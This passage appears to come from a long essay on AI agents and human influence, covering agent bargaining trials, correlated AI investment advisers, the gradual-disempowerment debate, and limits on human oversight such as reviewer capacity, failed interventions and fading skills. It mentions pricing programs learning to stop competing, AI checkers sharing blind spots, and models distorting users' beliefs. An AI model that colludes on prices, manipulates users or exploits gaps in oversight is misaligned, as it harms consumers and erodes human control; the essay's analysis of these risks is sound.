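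None of this clearly covers programs that learn from public prices without any underlying agreement, but officials have begun to press companies about them anyway. In a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said that a company can't have a serious compliance program if nobody there understands its pricing technology, and that "'The model did it' is not compliance". A columnist in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, worries instead that existing legal doctrine may reach too far when applied to autonomous agents.

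### The case for cheap bargaining

Software can also bargain on behalf of buyers, tenants and neighbours. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that this could give ordinary people a say in many things that firms and officials now decide for them. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining didn't take too much time and money.

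Suppose a delivery firm would save €30 by sending a van down a quiet street. Twenty households live there, and each would put up with the fumes for €1. A payment of €25 shared among them would leave everyone better off. But if finding each household and agreeing terms costs €5, bargaining with all twenty costs €100, so no deal is made. The council then bans all vans or lets them all through.

Krier expects personal AI agents to cut such costs to almost nothing. A parent's agent could ask for more money because her child has asthma, and neighbours' agents could drop the charge for a woman in labour on her way to hospital. Ten thousand residents could instantly form a bargaining group and name their price for a factory's pollution. These people have little influence today because organizing is so hard.

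The van comes down the street whichever side starts with the rights, but those rights determine whether the households are paid. If the households have a right to clean air, the firm must pay them at least €20. If the firm has a right to drive, the households would have to offer it more than €30 to stay away. Clean air is worth only €20 to them, so the van comes and they get nothing. Krier accepts this and says that democratic politics should settle the starting rights.

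As in other markets, people with more money also have more influence. If the households on a richer street want €5 each, the van has to pay €100 to use it, so the traffic goes to the poorer street. Krier gives a similar example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash. He suggests public subsidies for agents, and equal votes instead of payments on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood. But then somebody has to decide which matters go to a vote, and making that decision by bargaining would give the rich more influence over it too.

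A household could also hold out for €1,000 because it knows the deal needs everyone's agreement. Krier proposes that neighbours privately tell a program the least they would accept, and that the program make the developer or firm a single offer, with the same payment for everyone. He thinks this removes the reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't do so completely, because if everyone must accept the same payment, the household with the highest minimum sets it. He also suggests a fee for people who name absurd sums, which would help.

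A reader of the essay points out that some of the effort in bargaining is useful. A job application that took an evening to write showed that the applicant was interested, but AI now lets people send hundreds of tailored ones. Who provides the agents also matters a lot. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists on the same idea, says the outcome depends on whether agents work within one platform or across several. Amazon's decision to block Meta's shopping agent suggests that platforms will not always allow agents that work across several.

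Krier would keep the state. Courts would have to enforce the bargains, and governments would have to forbid acts that no payment can make acceptable, such as releasing a dangerous virus.

### Sixty-nine people and their agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small trial in which AI agents bargained over people's real belongings. The AI company set up a week-long market in December 2025 for 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents based on Claude then posted offers, haggled and closed deals, and nobody could step in once they had started. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. People then exchanged the goods.

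The company secretly ran the market four times with the same people, and only one run was for real. In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with the weaker agent did worse:

| | Effect of having the stronger agent |
|---|---|
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
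| Number of deals per person | about 2 more |
| Chance that an item sold | 7 percentage points higher, which could be chance |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger agent was worth roughly an eighth of that to a buyer or seller. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger agent represented the seller and $38 when the weaker one did.

People hardly seemed to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the stronger agent's deals at 4.05 and the weaker agent's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had the stronger agent in one mixed run and the weaker agent in another, 17 preferred their results with the stronger agent and 11 preferred their results with the weaker one. That split could easily be chance, but with so few people the survey could also have missed a real difference. Someone whose agent sells her bike for $38 also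 doesn't know that she might have got $65 for it.

Anthropic also found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its results. People could state what they wanted, but the quality of the model mattered more than their instructions about how to get it. This is a problem for Krier's proposal. He compares agents to phones, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, but a slightly worse agent can lose its owner money each time she uses it, unlike a slightly worse phone. Subsidies would give everyone an agent, but people who paid for better ones might still get better deals. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the agents, and they traded with colleagues, so the trial can't show how large the gap would be between strangers or between a customer's agent and a corporation's.

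### When many agents share one model

The agents in Anthropic's market had different instructions, but people who use AI to manage their savings may want much the same thing from much the same model. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a share market in which agents invest for many clients, to test whether the agents would all sell at once.

If the average correlation between two clients' views is *r*, a very large crowd of clients is only as diverse as 1/*r* independent investors. One provider accounted for 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026. At that concentration, Kohli's assumptions give an *r* of about 0.49, so millions of clients are only about as diverse as two independent investors. If all providers had equal shares, the number would rise only to about 3.5, because different models tend to give similar answers.

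Surprisingly, this didn't make crashes worse in the simulation. Agents with similar opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, which crowded particular shares without lowering the whole market. The larger falls came from automatic safety rules that were sensible for each client but made thousands of agents sell on the same day. For example, a client with 60% of her savings in shares might want her portfolio to swing by no more than 12% a year. If the market's swings double from 20% to 40%, her agent halves her shareholding to 30%.

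When agents held 5% of the market in Kohli's simulations, their own trading lowered share prices by at least 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. That was about 1.8 times the drop caused by programs that had the same opinions but reviewed each client monthly, although the ratio varied a lot between runs. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents holding 10% of the market, the shares in the model fell nearly 9 percentage points more than the 40% they actually lost.

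Sharing a model did matter when the model was wrong. A five-day error lowered the market by about 1% when it came from the dominant provider, which served 80% of the agents, and by about 0.2% when it came from one of ten equal providers.

Splitting the clients among ten providers made no difference to the ordinary sell-offs. Varying the safety rules between clients, spreading sales over five days and capping the agents' trading on bad days together reduced these sell-offs by 63%, at no measurable cost to the clients. These measures only work if a platform or a regulator applies them to many people at once, so no client could arrange them alone.

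The results are tentative. Kohli is an independent researcher working alone, his agents follow fixed rules instead of using language models, and his market has only 20 large American companies. Nobody knows how much money such agents manage.

### Who gets a say in the terms?

In *Who governs the swarm?*, Andrea Baronchelli (2026) uses Thomas Hobbes's account of representation to describe what these cases have in common. Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that a person who authorizes a representative is bound by the agreements the representative makes. An AI agent's owner is in much the same position. But when thousands of agents deal with one another, they also settle on going prices and standard terms that nobody authorized.

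In one of Baronchelli's experiments, groups of language-model agents earned rewards for choosing the same name as a partner. They settled on a shared name, and a group could develop a strong preference for one name even though no agent had that preference when tested alone. Inspecting each agent separately would therefore not have revealed the group's preference. People without an agent may be even worse off. Baronchelli cites a study in which language models choosing between comparable products or papers tended to favour those that a language model had described.

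He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He proposes asking whether someone harmed by an outcome many agents produced can reach anyone with the authority to fix it.

By that test, tenants have the most say here, because governments can sue the company that pools landlords' data and legislators can ban the practice. A motorist who pays more after two petrol stations install learning programs has much less say. There may be no agreement to complain about, and the station's manager may not know why the price is high. The motorist did not control the price before either, and human managers can also learn not to undercut one another. But she used to be able to reward the cheaper station by buying there, and that influence shrinks if neither station gains by being cheaper.

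The station's owner gets a higher margin and can still switch the program off, but he understands his own prices less well. Someone who would never have haggled over an old bike gains some influence over the price if an agent haggles for her, especially if the agent is good. So far, pricing software has helped sellers more than personal agents have helped buyers, partly because firms adopted their software years earlier. If good agents become cheap and work across many shops, buyers could recover some influence over prices by comparing every price in town, but only if some seller still has a reason to charge less.

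## Does people's influence depend on the economy needing them?

A driver who compares two petrol stations has some influence over the price because both stations want her money. Her employer also wants her work, and her government wants a share of her wages. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that much of ordinary people's influence comes from being wanted in these ways, and that people would lose that influence if machines could do their work. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as machines replace them in the economy, culture and the state, without any seizure of power.

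People use explicit influence on purpose, when they vote, choose between shops or go on strike. They have implicit influence because the economy and the state need their work, spending and cooperation. A government that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and teach them to read, even if they can't vote. Explicit influence often depends on implicit influence, since a strike works only if somebody needs the strikers' work. On 24 October 1975, about 90% of Iceland's women stopped work, including cooking and childcare. Schools and factories closed, and the next year parliament passed a law on equal rights.

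The argument has five steps:

1. AI becomes able to do most jobs as well as people, for less money.
2. Competition pushes firms to use it. Imagine two bakeries that each make €30,000 a year. One replaces its €40,000 buyer with a €2,000 program and spends the whole saving on cheaper bread. If the other matches its prices and keeps its buyer, it loses €8,000 a year. Managers come under the same pressure, because a firm whose director approves every order is slower than one whose director doesn't.
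3. People earn less, so they buy less, and firms have less reason to make what they want.
4. The state comes to depend on the machines' owners. In 2025 the US government got more than four-fifths of its revenue from individual income tax and payroll taxes, most of it on earnings. If wages shrink, it has to tax the owners instead. If machines can also replace soldiers and officials, it no longer needs those people to obey.
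5. Each loss makes the others more likely. Firms with more money can pay for more lobbying and produce more of what people read and watch. Voters may then find it harder to win laws that protect their incomes, and some may come to think that machines should be in charge.

All of this can happen without a machine disobeying anyone. The bakery's program does exactly what the baker wants, and the baker has good reason to install it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz likewise expects people to hand over power voluntarily even if every AI system does what its user and developer want. If better engineering made the programs more obedient, the baker would be more willing to replace his buyer.

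### An economy of 100 units

Kulveit and colleagues start from the American economy, where they put consumer spending at about 70% of output and labour's share of income at about 60%. Consumer spending was still about 68% of output in 2025. But labour's share had fallen to 53.8% by the third quarter of that year, according to the best-known official measure, which covers businesses outside farming. That was the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Most of the drop from above 60% came between 2000 and the early 2010s, before modern AI.

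A hypothetical economy can show how much wages matter. It produces 100 units of goods a year. Ninety-five households live on wages, and five own all the firms. Then machines take over most of the work, and wages fall from 60 units to 10. In one version, the five owners keep the rest. In the other, the 95 households also receive 50 units as dividends on their own shares or as payments from the state.

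| | Before | Machines, few owners | Machines, shared income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages of the 95 households | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Their dividends or state payments | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| **What they buy** | **60** | **10** | **60** |
| What the owners buy for themselves | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| What the owners invest in machines and buildings | 30 | 70 | 30 |

When there are few owners, a builder earns more by building power stations for other firms' machines than bakeries for the 95 households. The households can still buy whatever they like, but they have only 10 units to spend. If income is shared, they buy as much as they did when they worked, so firms have the same reason to please them. Whether falling wages end people's influence as buyers therefore depends on who gets the other 90 units.

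The 70 units of investment may never lead to anyone consuming more. An owner who wants the largest firm in the world can reinvest forever, and so can a program he has told to make the firm grow. An economist might object that people build machines in order to consume more later, but this is true only of some owners, such as one who wants a bigger house.

Shared income is also less secure than wages. If the 95 households stopped work in the first economy, most production would stop. In the third, a strike would hardly affect production, and refusing their dividends would give them no leverage. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut it by about half, to $1,022, to reduce a budget deficit. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Alaskans could vote against politicians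 who cut the dividend, but it wasn't payment for work they could withhold.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may live better than ever. If the machines raised output to 1,000 units and the 95 households received 100 of them, the households would be two-thirds richer than when they earned 60, but they would be buying a tenth of what the economy made, down from six-tenths. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get even the necessities, perhaps because firms outbid them for land and electricity. The households would be heading that way if they received only 10 of the 1,000 units. Relative disempowerment is easier to miss because people are less likely to complain when they haven't become poorer.

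### Useful people with no say

Susan Calvin's argument overlooks implicit influence. An economy can serve people who don't steer it, provided that it needs them.

In 1348 and 1349 the Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people. The surviving labourers had no vote, and in 1351 parliament ordered them to work for the wages they had earned before the plague. But landlords needed someone to bring in the harvest, and a labourer who didn't like one landlord's offer could often slip away to another. By the mid-1400s, a labourer's wages bought roughly twice as much as before the plague. The labourers had set no goal for wages in general and had no means of correcting them, so they would have failed most of the five tests of control. They still did well because landlords couldn't replace them, as landlords with harvesting machines could have.

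Even people who never controlled the economy could stop being useful to the powerful, and that usefulness has protected many of them, though nobody planned it.

But that protection has often failed. In parts of eastern Europe, landlords who were short of workers tied peasants to the land by law. Cotton growers in the American South depended completely on enslaved people, who had no say. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates today, foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents and do most of the work, but they can't vote and the authorities can deport them. Being useful gives people influence only if they can withhold their work or take it elsewhere, so Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies best to societies where workers are already fairly free.

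### Governments that live on oil

Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' money. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that a state living on taxes from AI, like one living on oil, would lose its reason to look after people. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Venezuelans do, but most Saudis and Omanis do not. Saudi citizens pay no income tax on their salaries and get free schooling and health care. When revolts spread across the Arab world in early 2011, King Abdullah promised them about $130 billion in housing, jobs and benefits.

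Saudi Arabia, however, holds no national elections. Its citizens live rather like the people of the invented town under the kind machine, in that the ruler looks after them but they can't replace him. His spending in 2011 suggests that he wanted to avoid a revolt, and so needed their acquiescence even if he didn't need their taxes.

The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and reported in 2001 that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for income. One explanation is that rulers who don't tax people face fewer demands for a say in return. But a country may have been undemocratic long before anyone found oil there. To address this, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time, some from 1800, and reported in 2011 that they generally did not become less democratic as their oil income grew.

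Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data in 2014 and found that oil began to hinder democracy around 1980. They attribute the change to governments nationalising their oil in the 1970s, because foreign companies had kept much of the profit until then. If they are right, the harm came once rulers could collect the money themselves, which supports the fourth step of the argument. The finding is less alarming for democracies, because oil seems to keep autocrats in power more than it topples elected governments. Norway already had strong parties and an honest tax office when it found oil in 1969, and its voters still decide how much of the money to spend.

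Even the richest oil state still needs people to work as teachers, nurses and palace guards. Full automation would reduce the need for workers further than oil wealth ever has, and no country has reached that point, so its effect on people's influence is untested.

### How people got the vote

If rulers share power only with people they need, the vote should spread to people when they are needed as soldiers, workers or taxpayers. Sometimes it did, as in Britain, which gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30 in 1918, after relying on soldiers and munitions workers for more than three years to fight the First World War. But New Zealand gave women the vote in peacetime, in 1893.

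Fear of unrest also won people political influence. In the autumn of 1830, English farm labourers began smashing the threshing machines that had taken their winter work, in what became known as the Swing Riots. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places close to the riots were more likely to elect reformers the following year. In 1832 Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, which gave the vote to many more middle-class men but gave most of the labourers nothing.

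Adam Przeworski, a political scientist, compared extensions of the vote around the world in a 2009 paper. Poorer men mostly gained it after unrest, while women more often gained it when parties hoped to win their support. Economic need is therefore only one source of political power. Unrest worries rulers partly because soldiers might refuse to shoot, and replacing soldiers with machines could remove that worry. Competition between parties makes politicians need people's votes, whether or not those people have jobs.

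### Pensioners

A reader of Kulveit's post *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* asked why modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Pensioners are the hardest case for the hypothesis that people's influence depends on the economy needing them, because most have stopped working but politicians are still afraid of them.

In July 2024 the British government announced it would stop paying a winter heating allowance of up to £300 to about ten million pensioners. After months of anger and poor local election results, it restored the allowance to about nine million of them in June 2025. Older people also vote more than younger people. In the 2024 American presidential election, about 75% of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with 48% of those aged 18 to 24.

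Another reader answered that people who take part in the economy care about relatives who don't. Workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, so some of them defend the taxes that pay for pensions. In a fully automated economy, everyone but a few owners would be in the pensioners' position, and those owners might have no such ties to most of the people they supported. Voters also have less influence when a government needs someone else's money more urgently than it needs their votes. Greek governments cut pensions repeatedly after 2010, despite fierce protests, because foreign lenders made it a condition of their loans.

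Pensioners show that people can keep a good deal of political power after they stop working, as long as politicians have to win elections. So for the hypothesis to hold in a democracy, wages would have to fall and elections would also have to stop deciding much.

### Would people put up with it?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would become powerless so quietly. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback in which each loss of influence leads to the next. He argues that societies also have feedback that counteracts such losses, as when layoffs lead to protests, and the protests lead to laws or strikes that slow the layoffs.

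His historical examples include the Swing Riots and the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines from 1811. He admits that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect. But he thinks the people AI displaces may organise better, because many are highly skilled. The Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 won limits on the studios' use of AI.

Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would change in the same way. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, China's Communist Party can control how firms deploy AI, and the United States leaves more to companies. He expects conflicts within countries too, perhaps between people whose jobs depend on AI firms and people who have lost their jobs to those firms. These differences and conflicts make a single, permanent and worldwide loss of influence harder to predict from current trends.

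People can also react before anything has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can bring it down, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. A forecast that people will lose control to AI might instead help prevent that loss, by alarming them enough to act. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

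The hypothesis has a serious gap in its treatment of revolt. In the invented economy, the 95 households would be unlikely to accept a fall in their wages from 60 units to 10. Jedlička criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for discussing revolt only briefly and for assuming that security forces equipped with AI would suppress it.

But the timing works against the protesters. While wages are still at 50, a strike would do great damage, but most people have lost little and may not want one. Once wages are at 10, nearly everyone has a reason to strike, but a strike would barely slow production. Voting doesn't automatically weaken as wages fall, so elections might matter more than unions. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He identifies ways the slide could stop but doesn't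 estimate how likely any of them is.

### Who would be left in charge?

The AI researcher Tom Davidson disputes the economic steps instead. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, he accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that they would still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all the income goes to human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, owners can make more copies until those wages fall to the cost of running the computers, or governments can tax the wages. He expects a small number of people to end up with power. This matches the invented economy with few owners, where the five owners decide what happens to 90 of the 100 units.

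Even if most people lost power to a few, Davidson doesn't see why those few would lose it too, provided their machines do what they want. A few dozen leaders of governments and AI companies could get honest warnings from their own AI advisers and agree to stop. He guesses that if engineers work out how to make AI do what people want, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

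Kulveit replied in a comment that owning something in name may not mean much. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name. Kings once set those taxes and decided how to spend them, but the king now has almost no say in either. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, similarly told Robert Wiblin in an interview that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth.

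The royal example is less gentle than Kulveit suggests. As another commenter on Davidson's notes pointed out, Charles I was executed after trying to overrule Parliament, and James II lost his throne. If owners lost power to machines this way, that would be closer to a violent takeover than to gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud's example of the aristocrats fits gradual disempowerment better, since nobody had to overthrow them for factory owners to become richer. But the factory owners were people with their own plans, which Davidson's obedient machines would lack.

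Another co-author answered that leaders might give up power knowingly. Someone could accept being rich and powerful for a hundred years and then letting his AI systems do as they please with his empire. If enough people took such a deal, others would have to take similar risks to keep up. Whether they would have to depends on how fiercely they compete, and Davidson thinks a handful of companies and countries could restrain themselves.

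The 95 households have lost their influence whether five owners end up in charge or nobody does. The dispute still matters for who could give it back, because owners might be persuaded to share, and the state could tax them while it was still strong enough to do so.

### Can the state make up for lost wages?

Many critics expect the state to step in. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes giving AI systems a legal form similar to a company, argues that governments could redistribute income to people who lose their jobs, and that people would still be able to vote and regulate AI. Davidson suggests a scheme less dependent on yearly political decisions. The state would tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income like that of the 95 households with shares.

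In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit compares reassurances about people's influence to a shell game, in which the pea is always under another cup. People who hear that wages may vanish say the state will redistribute income. If they hear that the state may stop looking after people, they say democratic culture will hold it to account. If they hear that AI may reshape culture, they go back to economics or government. He considers each answer reasonable by itself, but objects that the economy, the state and culture would all rely less on people at the same time, so each would be weaker just when it had to make up for failures in the others.

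Davidson responded that the economy, culture and the state mostly serve people fairly well in democracies now, and asked why they wouldn't keep one another that way. Voters with money, for example, could elect a government that protected their money. Kulveit's co-author agreed that the economy and culture are closely linked, but thought they could just as easily go wrong together.

Neither side has much evidence, because no society has stopped needing most of its people. The limited evidence suggests that whether people keep their influence depends on how much they had to begin with. Norway's democracy was already strong when the oil money came, and it lasted. This supports Davidson's view for rich democracies, at least while their elections are still fair, and Kulveit's for countries where people already have little say.

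A state that supports people who no longer earn also has more power over them. In the discussion of Davidson's notes, a commenter answering on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that someone who loses her savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension might. Davidson hopes that because the process is gradual, people will have time to understand it and respond with AI's help. But the 95 households would find it harder to bargain for shares if they waited until firms no longer needed their work.

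### Modelling and measuring it

How much warning people would get depends on how firms replace them. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which firms can employ people, machines or both. While firms employ both, better AI can displace workers gradually. Once competition has sorted the economy into all-human and all-machine firms, a small further improvement in AI can put every all-human firm out of business at once. Unemployment could therefore rise slowly for years and then jump. This is a mathematical possibility, not a forecast, but it gives some reason to doubt that job losses that start gradually will stay gradual.

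*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes how people might lose control even if they had plenty to spend. In its model, people decide what they want, machines do the work, and a shrinking group of people checks the results. Machines' output can grow faster than people's ability to check it. For example, a clothing firm's program might report making a million warm coats when half of them leak. A second AI system can help check the coats, but it may miss the same faults if it resembles the first. The paper calls the result a "Hollow Economy", with high measured output that is worth much less to people than it appears. It also describes forces that could prevent this outcome. The 95 households with shared income would face the same risk, because their spending steers production only if they can tell good coats from bad ones.

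*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a chain of events from capable AI, through widespread use and lost jobs, to people who can't afford to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the chain, by making sure people's needs are met. The chain leaves out the protests and laws that Jedlička would add. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is more cautious about a similar path. It stresses that depending on AI doesn't necessarily disempower anyone, since people often delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals and rules.

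Direct measurements are still rare and cover only a small part of the hypothesis. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead her to act against her values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and were more common when people asked about personal matters such as relationships. Relying on the AI's advice didn't count by itself. A person could show none of these signs in any conversation and still lose her job to a program, so the study is little evidence of whether the economy needs her. It suggests that people will compete with colleagues who use AI before they compete with AI working alone. In that case, labour's share of income might hold up for a while even as some workers lose out, and a national average would be slow to show who had lost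 influence.

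## Could people take back what they have delegated?

People who notice late that they have lost influence may want to take some decisions back from the machines. In 1960 two computing pioneers disagreed in *Science* about how worrying such a delay would be. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that people may not understand what a fast machine is doing until long after it has finished. He compared them to a patient who can't stand up because he can't feel the position of his legs, even though his muscles work. Being able to turn a machine off is little help to people who don't know when to do it. In one of his examples, a factory's machines make as many bottles as they can, and the owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped them.

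Part of Wiener's evidence was a program that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel replied four months later. In the passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, unless it malfunctions, its output comes only from what people have put into it. Any intentions it seems to have, he says, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

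Samuel's reply fits many of the failures since then. A person told the program in the 2010 crash to sell at any price, and people wrote the Texas formula that made blackouts look like spare capacity. But people can give a machine instructions without knowing what it will do with them. Samuel's own program played checkers better than he did, and a shop owner who tells a pricing program only to make money may find that it has stopped competing on price with the shop across the road.

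Wiener's point about speed has held up better. The 2010 crash was over in half an hour, and investigators took nearly five months to explain it. He also argued that nobody can have a servant who is both completely intelligent and completely obedient, and gave the example of clever Greek slaves, who he thought must often have managed their Roman masters. That comparison is harder to judge, because the slaves had interests of their own, and whether a program has any depends on how people build and train it.

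Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". After Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained of people who blamed computers for human failings. But he conceded that Wiener had been calmer in 1952 because Wiener then expected computers to stay far cruder than brains, and that the gap had since narrowed greatly.

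Samuel and Wiener were partly answering different questions. Samuel was explaining where a machine's goals come from, and Wiener was asking whether people can step in before the damage is done. Both points could apply to the bottle factory, whose owner could set the machine's goal and still go bankrupt before stepping in.

### The right to intervene and the ability to do it

People can have the legal right to stop or overrule a machine but lack the ability to do so effectively. This happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares. Its staff had installed new trading software on seven servers but missed an eighth, which began sending a stream of unwanted orders when the market opened. The staff guessed that the new software was to blame and removed it from the seven servers, which then sent unwanted orders too. The firm lost more than $460 million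 in 45 minutes and survived only because investors rescued it.

John Glenn, the first American to orbit the Earth, did much better in February 1962. When his capsule's automatic steering began to fail, he steered by hand. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) recounts how the critic Lewis Mumford used the episode to argue for human control. Glenn had about three hours of flight left and could tell what was wrong. He had trained with hand controls, which still worked, and he lost little by switching to them. Knight's staff had hardly any time and misunderstood the fault.

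A new technology can leave people with the right to reverse a decision but take away the time they need to do it. Hong notes that an American president who sent bombers had two or three hours to call them back. With missiles, he had only a few minutes to decide and could not recall them after launch.

### Errors against reviewers

Suppose a supermarket chain's program places 6,000 orders an hour, and an employee checks 20 of them at random each hour. If one order in 1,000 is wrong, she has to check 1,000 orders on average to find the first mistake. That takes 50 hours, and the program makes 300 mistakes in that time.

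Now suppose a fault makes one order in ten wrong. She finds a mistake after ten checks on average, which takes half an hour. But the program is now making 600 mistakes an hour, so it has again made 300. The error rate cancels out:

average errors before she finds one = program's speed ÷ reviewer's speed = 6,000 ÷ 20 = 300

The program also keeps running after she finds a mistake. If she needs two more hours to work out the cause, the rare fault adds 12 mistakes and the common one adds 1,200. Ten reviewers would cut the 300 to 30, but a program ten times as fast would bring the number back to 300. Checking every order would take 300 people, so the chain would save little by using the program.

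Complaints and alarms help by pointing her to the worst mistakes. The chain could also have the program hold any order more than three times its usual size, but this catches only the kind of mistake somebody anticipated. A delay is more general, because if no order leaves the warehouse before six in the evening, she can cancel any of the day's mistakes without working faster. This is why it matters so much whether an action is reversible. A delay keeps a bread order reversible until six, but it wouldn't work for electricity, which can't wait.

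### Back to paper

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya wiped computers at Maersk, then the world's largest container shipping company. Port staff could not tell what was in the containers, and lorries queued outside the gates. Employees took bookings through personal email and WhatsApp and kept track of cargo on paper. The company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the following January that employees had handled about 80% of the usual volume by hand during the ten days it took to rebuild the network. Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

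That is impressive, even if the chairman exaggerated somewhat. But the staff only had to manage until the same system was restored, and they were lucky that it could be. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that the only surviving copy of some essential network data was in an office in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected from the network before the malware arrived.

In December 2022, a winter storm forced so many changes at Southwest Airlines that its software could no longer match crews to flights. Staff tried to match them by phone, but new cancellations kept undoing the schedules they had just repaired. The airline cancelled about 16,900 flights in the last ten days of the year and recovered by flying only about a third of its schedule for several days. The software had let the airline grow too large for people to run by hand, though they could still run a smaller one.

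The British retailer Marks & Spencer also had to order and distribute food by hand after a cyberattack in April 2025. Some shelves were empty, and some food went to waste. The company stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and expected to lose about £300 million in profit.

Older equipment can make recovery easier. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers by remotely opening switches at substations. Engineers drove out, closed the switches by hand, and restored power within about six hours. Security researchers warned that some American utilities would find this harder because they depended more on automatic controls. Utilities save money every year by replacing old switches, and they face the harder recovery only in an emergency.

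### Skills that fade

In all four emergencies, some people still knew how to do the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation makes this less likely over time. It leaves people to take over in the most difficult situations but takes away the routine work they used to practise on.

Good measurements from trading floors and control rooms are scarce. The closest business case is a Finnish accounting firm that Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described in 2023. Its accountants had long relied on software to track clients' buildings and machinery. When the firm dropped the software, they discovered they no longer knew how to do this work properly. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss while the software was running.

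In 2025 researchers reported on four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study compared different patients at different times, so something else, such as a heavier workload, might explain part of the fall.

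Pilots seem to keep some skills much better than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Most could still handle the aircraft well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. If this holds for other work, a stock manager who has relied on a program for years could still phone the bakery but might not know how much bread to order.

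People can relearn a skill they have given up if somebody still has it. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars, then resumed in the 2010s, partly because an enemy might jam GPS. But training officers takes far longer than switching off a satellite signal.

### Could a market become impossible to disentangle?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the obstacles to reinforce one another until people can't take back what they have delegated. Companies would adopt AI because their competitors had, and managing the faster pace would then require still more AI. People would lose the skills to take over. Eventually, nobody could separate essential markets and infrastructure from AI "without risking collapse".

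This is plausible for a sudden shutdown. Maersk lost hundreds of millions of dollars in a few weeks, and it was only one company, with customers who could wait. But Hendrycks and colleagues also call the entanglement irreversible, and they support this with an analogy to power grids but no data. The analogy doesn't fully support their claim, because Britain changed how it generated electricity even though it could not do without its grid. Coal produced about 40% of the country's electricity in 2012, and the last coal-fired station closed in September 2024.

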